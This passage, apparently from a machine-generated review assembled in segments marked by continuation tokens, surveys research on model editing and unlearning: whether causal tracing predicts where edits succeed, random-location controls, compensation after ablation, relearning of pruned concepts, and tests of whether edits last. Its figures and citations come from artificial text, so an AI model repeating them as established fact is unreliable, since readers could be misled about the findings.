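(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new answer. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points.

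That figure exaggerates the failure a little. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left plenty for a useful predictor to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

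Tracing was still informative on average, since it had pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found much the same in models that fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Both tracing and editing gave the strongest results in early to middle layers at that token, but the best layers did not match exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing them.

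### Overriding a fact stored elsewhere

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information at another. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to a running total. Suppose layers 16 to 20 add 5 to the score of "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that adds 12 to the score of "Paris" makes the model answer "Paris", even if the later layers still add their 5.

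On this account, tracing which signals carry the fact in the intact model is a different problem from finding where an edit would best alter the answer. Hase and colleagues left this explanation for others to test, and noted that it would be surprising if true, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones.

A successful restoration in tracing also does not prove that the restored signal contained the answer. *TULIP* (2026) points out that the model receiving the signal already stores the fact, so its later layers may complete the answer themselves.

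### From inserting a fact to removing a dependence

Erasing a fact is more like removing a bias than inserting a fact is, and tracing hardly predicted whether erasure would succeed either. But erasure here meant changing weights until the true answer became unlikely, and an edit can do that by making other answers more likely. Pruning and ablation only remove parts of the network, so they don't have this option. If a cue reaches the output through node A, zeroing an unrelated node B leaves the cue's effect intact.

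Overriding a dependence is also harder than overriding one fact. Suppose a classifier adds 5 to its score for men and subtracts 5 for women. An edit elsewhere in the network can cancel this only by subtracting 5 for men and adding 5 for women, so it has to change a component that receives information about sex. Many components of a large network probably receive it. Location should therefore matter most for edits that only remove components, and least for edits that search freely for new values.

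An experiment on truthfulness fits this prediction. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied a language model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had selected the 16 heads whose signals best helped a linear classifier tell true answers from false ones, and added a fixed vector to each head's output. Wang and Veitch repeated the edit 16 times, each time with 16 randomly chosen heads. Editing the selected heads worked much better, and editing the random ones often had no noticeable effect.

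They then trained the added vectors, and the rule that sets their strength, on pairs of true and false answers. After this training, editing random heads often worked as well as editing the selected ones, and both came close to the result of an edit that could use every head. Of 24 heads drawn at random and edited one at a time, five matched that result, and the linear classifier had not done well on any of the five.

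A random control can thus lead to opposite conclusions about the same heads, depending on how well the experimenter has optimized the edit. This may explain why tests of two other methods gave different results, though that is still a guess. FairFLRep searches for new values in a classifier's last layer, and the choice of weights made little difference in most of its tests. BISE can only switch filters off, and random filters did clearly worse than selected ones in its tests. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most editing research concerns stated facts. What this research has found about location may therefore not apply to other things a model learns.

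### Editing a known storage location

Tracing might fail simply because it finds the wrong place. To rule this out, Lee, Hwang and colleagues decided in advance where two language models would store some information (*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, 2025). They were studying unlearning, which is training a model further so that it loses particular knowledge.

Researchers first trained each model on questions about most of the invented authors in a set. They then taught it about the remaining authors while changing only a random 10% of the feed-forward neurons' outgoing weight vectors. To make the model unlearn those remaining authors, they changed either the same 10% or a different random 10%. They compared the areas under the trade-off curves between forgetting and retention, where a larger area is better.

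The true location had no clear advantage over a random one. With one unlearning method on Llama 3.1, the area was 0.619 for the true location and 0.625 for the random one. The p-values for all four methods on both models were above 0.3. Five runs per condition could miss a small advantage but should have shown a large one. In a separate test, three existing ways of locating knowledge all gave smaller areas than random selection in both models.

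In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) used a similar design but also tested whether the knowledge came back. They inserted personal details of invented people into chosen weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. To measure how precisely an unlearning method targets the weights that store the details, they calculated the probability that a random storage weight has a higher change score than a random other weight, where 0.5 is chance. SimNPO, a leading method that can change any weight, scored only 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model. Yet it suppressed the addresses nearly as well as a simple method that scored 0.915 and was restricted to the storage weights.

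The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues trained the edited models on other people's details and then tried 200 times to extract the forgotten ones. Editing only the storage weights led to the fewest leaked email addresses, but SimNPO protected numerical details, such as phone numbers, equally well. The restricted method also used a different training objective from the other methods, so location may not explain the whole advantage. Applying the same method to a random set of weights of equal size would separate the effect of location from that of the objective.

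These results are compatible because a model can stop giving an answer even though the weights that store it have barely changed. A test of outputs alone may therefore show no benefit from editing those weights.

### Looking up a fact and extracting it

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that some ways of choosing where to edit are much better than others. Models seem to recall a fact in two stages. Certain feed-forward blocks look up information about the subject, and later components extract the part relevant to the prompt. Guo and colleagues suspected that methods which measure effects on the output, such as causal tracing, tend to pick out components in the extraction stage. An edit there would leave the fact available by other routes.

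They tested this in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by editing which sport each model associated with 16 or 64 athletes. To find the lookup stage, they trained linear classifiers on each layer's signals to identify an athlete's sport, and chose the layers where accuracy rose rapidly. They then trained only the feed-forward blocks in those layers. For comparison, they let edits guided by causal tracing change the same number of parameters.

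Editing the lookup stage was much more robust. When the questions were changed to multiple choice, these edits produced the new answer more often than edits elsewhere, by a margin of more than 40%. Guo and colleagues also retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup stage.

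Here, choosing where to edit by finding where information appears gave more durable edits than choosing by measured effects on the output. Estimated effects were the better guide for the dictionary features for race, but that experiment measured only the immediate result. The best place to edit for an immediate result may differ from the best place for a lasting one, because a late component can have a large effect on the output even though the information it uses remains available earlier in the network.

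Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, used causal tests to locate hazardous knowledge in three models and projection to remove it. The models kept about 95% of their general ability, compared with 87% to 88% when the whole model was trained to a similar level of forgetting. Further training still brought the knowledge back, but more slowly. Because the method changes both the location and the form of the edit, this comparison does not isolate the benefit of location.

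### Compensation after ablation

An edit can lose some of its effect immediately, without further training, because the remaining components respond to the change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter language model with 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer directly added to the score of the intact model's most likely token.

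In some examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation. Late feed-forward blocks, which often lower that token's score, also lowered it less. When a middle layer was ablated, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Removing a middle attention layer that had contributed 10 points would therefore lower the final score by about 3.

This model's training did not randomly switch parts off, so it can't have learned to cope with missing parts that way, as some networks do. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that models also compensate for the loss of single attention heads across ordinary text, though the compensation is imperfect and noisy.

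Ranking components by their direct contributions therefore tends to overestimate the effect of removing them. Measuring the output after removing a component avoids this error, but only for that removal. McGrath and colleagues studied factual answers, and an unwanted dependence may behave differently. Repeating their measurement with a bias score instead of the token's score would show how much of the dependence later layers restore.

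### Relearning removed concepts

Further training gives a network more opportunity to recover what an edit removed. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They trained three language models to recognise names of people, places and organisations, then removed the concept of place names.

They ranked neurons by the absolute difference between their average activation on place names and on other words. They set the weights of the top half of all neurons to zero, then retrained the model on the original task for eight passes through the data. The table shows F1 across all kinds of names. F1 combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

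| Model and neurons pruned | Before | After pruning | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, selected | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.924 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT-2, selected | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.472 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT-2, random | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.402 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all its ability and regained most of it in two passes. The neurons that responded most to place names were originally most common in the last layer, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. Neurons that took over the concept had often already responded to something related. One that originally responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" later also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

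DistilGPT-2 is a less convincing case. Pruning the selected neurons did much less damage than pruning random ones, so the ranking had evidently missed many neurons that mattered for the task. The model may have recovered quickly only because the pruning had done little damage.

The speed of DistilBERT's recovery does not prove that much of the concept survived pruning, because the models took two passes to regain most of the task and had originally learned it in three. The retraining data also included labels for place names, which taught the concept directly. For a biased classifier, the equivalent would be retraining on the original skewed data, where relying on the cue still lowers the error. Lo and colleagues therefore show that a network can relearn a concept after pruning, but not that the concept would return during training on unrelated data.

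### Testing whether an edit lasts

To test whether an edit lasts, researchers should train the edited network further on the kind of ordinary data its users would add, and measure bias and accuracy at several points during that training. Fine-tuning can change which edges matter, so the dependence may return through edges that the edit didn't change, and checking only the edited components would miss this.

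The result is hard to interpret without a second network that never had the dependence, such as one trained on balanced data. If both networks get the same further training and the edited one becomes biased sooner, some of the dependence probably survived the edit. If they become biased at the same rate, the edited network is learning the dependence afresh from the new data. Guo and colleagues instead retrained on half of the facts and tested on the rest, which works only when the facts are independent of each other. They point out that this test fails when every edited athlete plays the same sport, because a model can reasonably generalise from one half to the other. A bias is also a general pattern, so comparing the edited network with a second network is the better test.

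The test also needs inputs unlike those used to select the components. In the sports experiment, multiple-choice questions revealed weaknesses that the original prompts did not. Putting the label before the name did the same for the edits to dictionary features. Paraphrases alone are a weaker check because the model still answers in the same form.

Finally, someone has to look for information that remains inside the network after the output has changed. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, recommend examining the weights as well as the behaviour. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, examine the signals instead. They need three models: the original, the edited one, and one that never saw the information. At each layer, they copy the signal from the third model into the original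 and record the drop D in the log-probability of the correct answer. Then they do the same with the edited model's signal and record the drop E. The score is

Σ D · (E/D) / Σ D,

with each ratio E/D limited to the range from 0 to 1, and with layers left out if D is very small. Suppose D is 2 at one layer and 1 at another, and E is 0.5 and 1. The ratios are 0.25 and 1, so the score is (2 × 0.25 + 1 × 1)/3 = 0.5, which means that about half of the information is gone.

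The third model also helps address the objection in *TULIP*. If the original model's later layers can complete the answer themselves, even the signal from a model that never saw the information causes little drop, and that layer does not count.

Lee, Kim and Jo compared this score with 19 others and found it the best at distinguishing models trained with the information from models trained without it, with an accuracy measure of 0.971 where chance is 0.5. They also tested how stable each score was after one pass of retraining on the forgotten data and after storing the weights with 4 bits each. Developers often compress models before release, so lower precision is worth including in a durability test.

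Information that remains in a network is a risk even when it does not affect the output, because later training can make the network rely on it again. In the biography experiment with LEACE, refitting only the final classifier undid most of the improvement.
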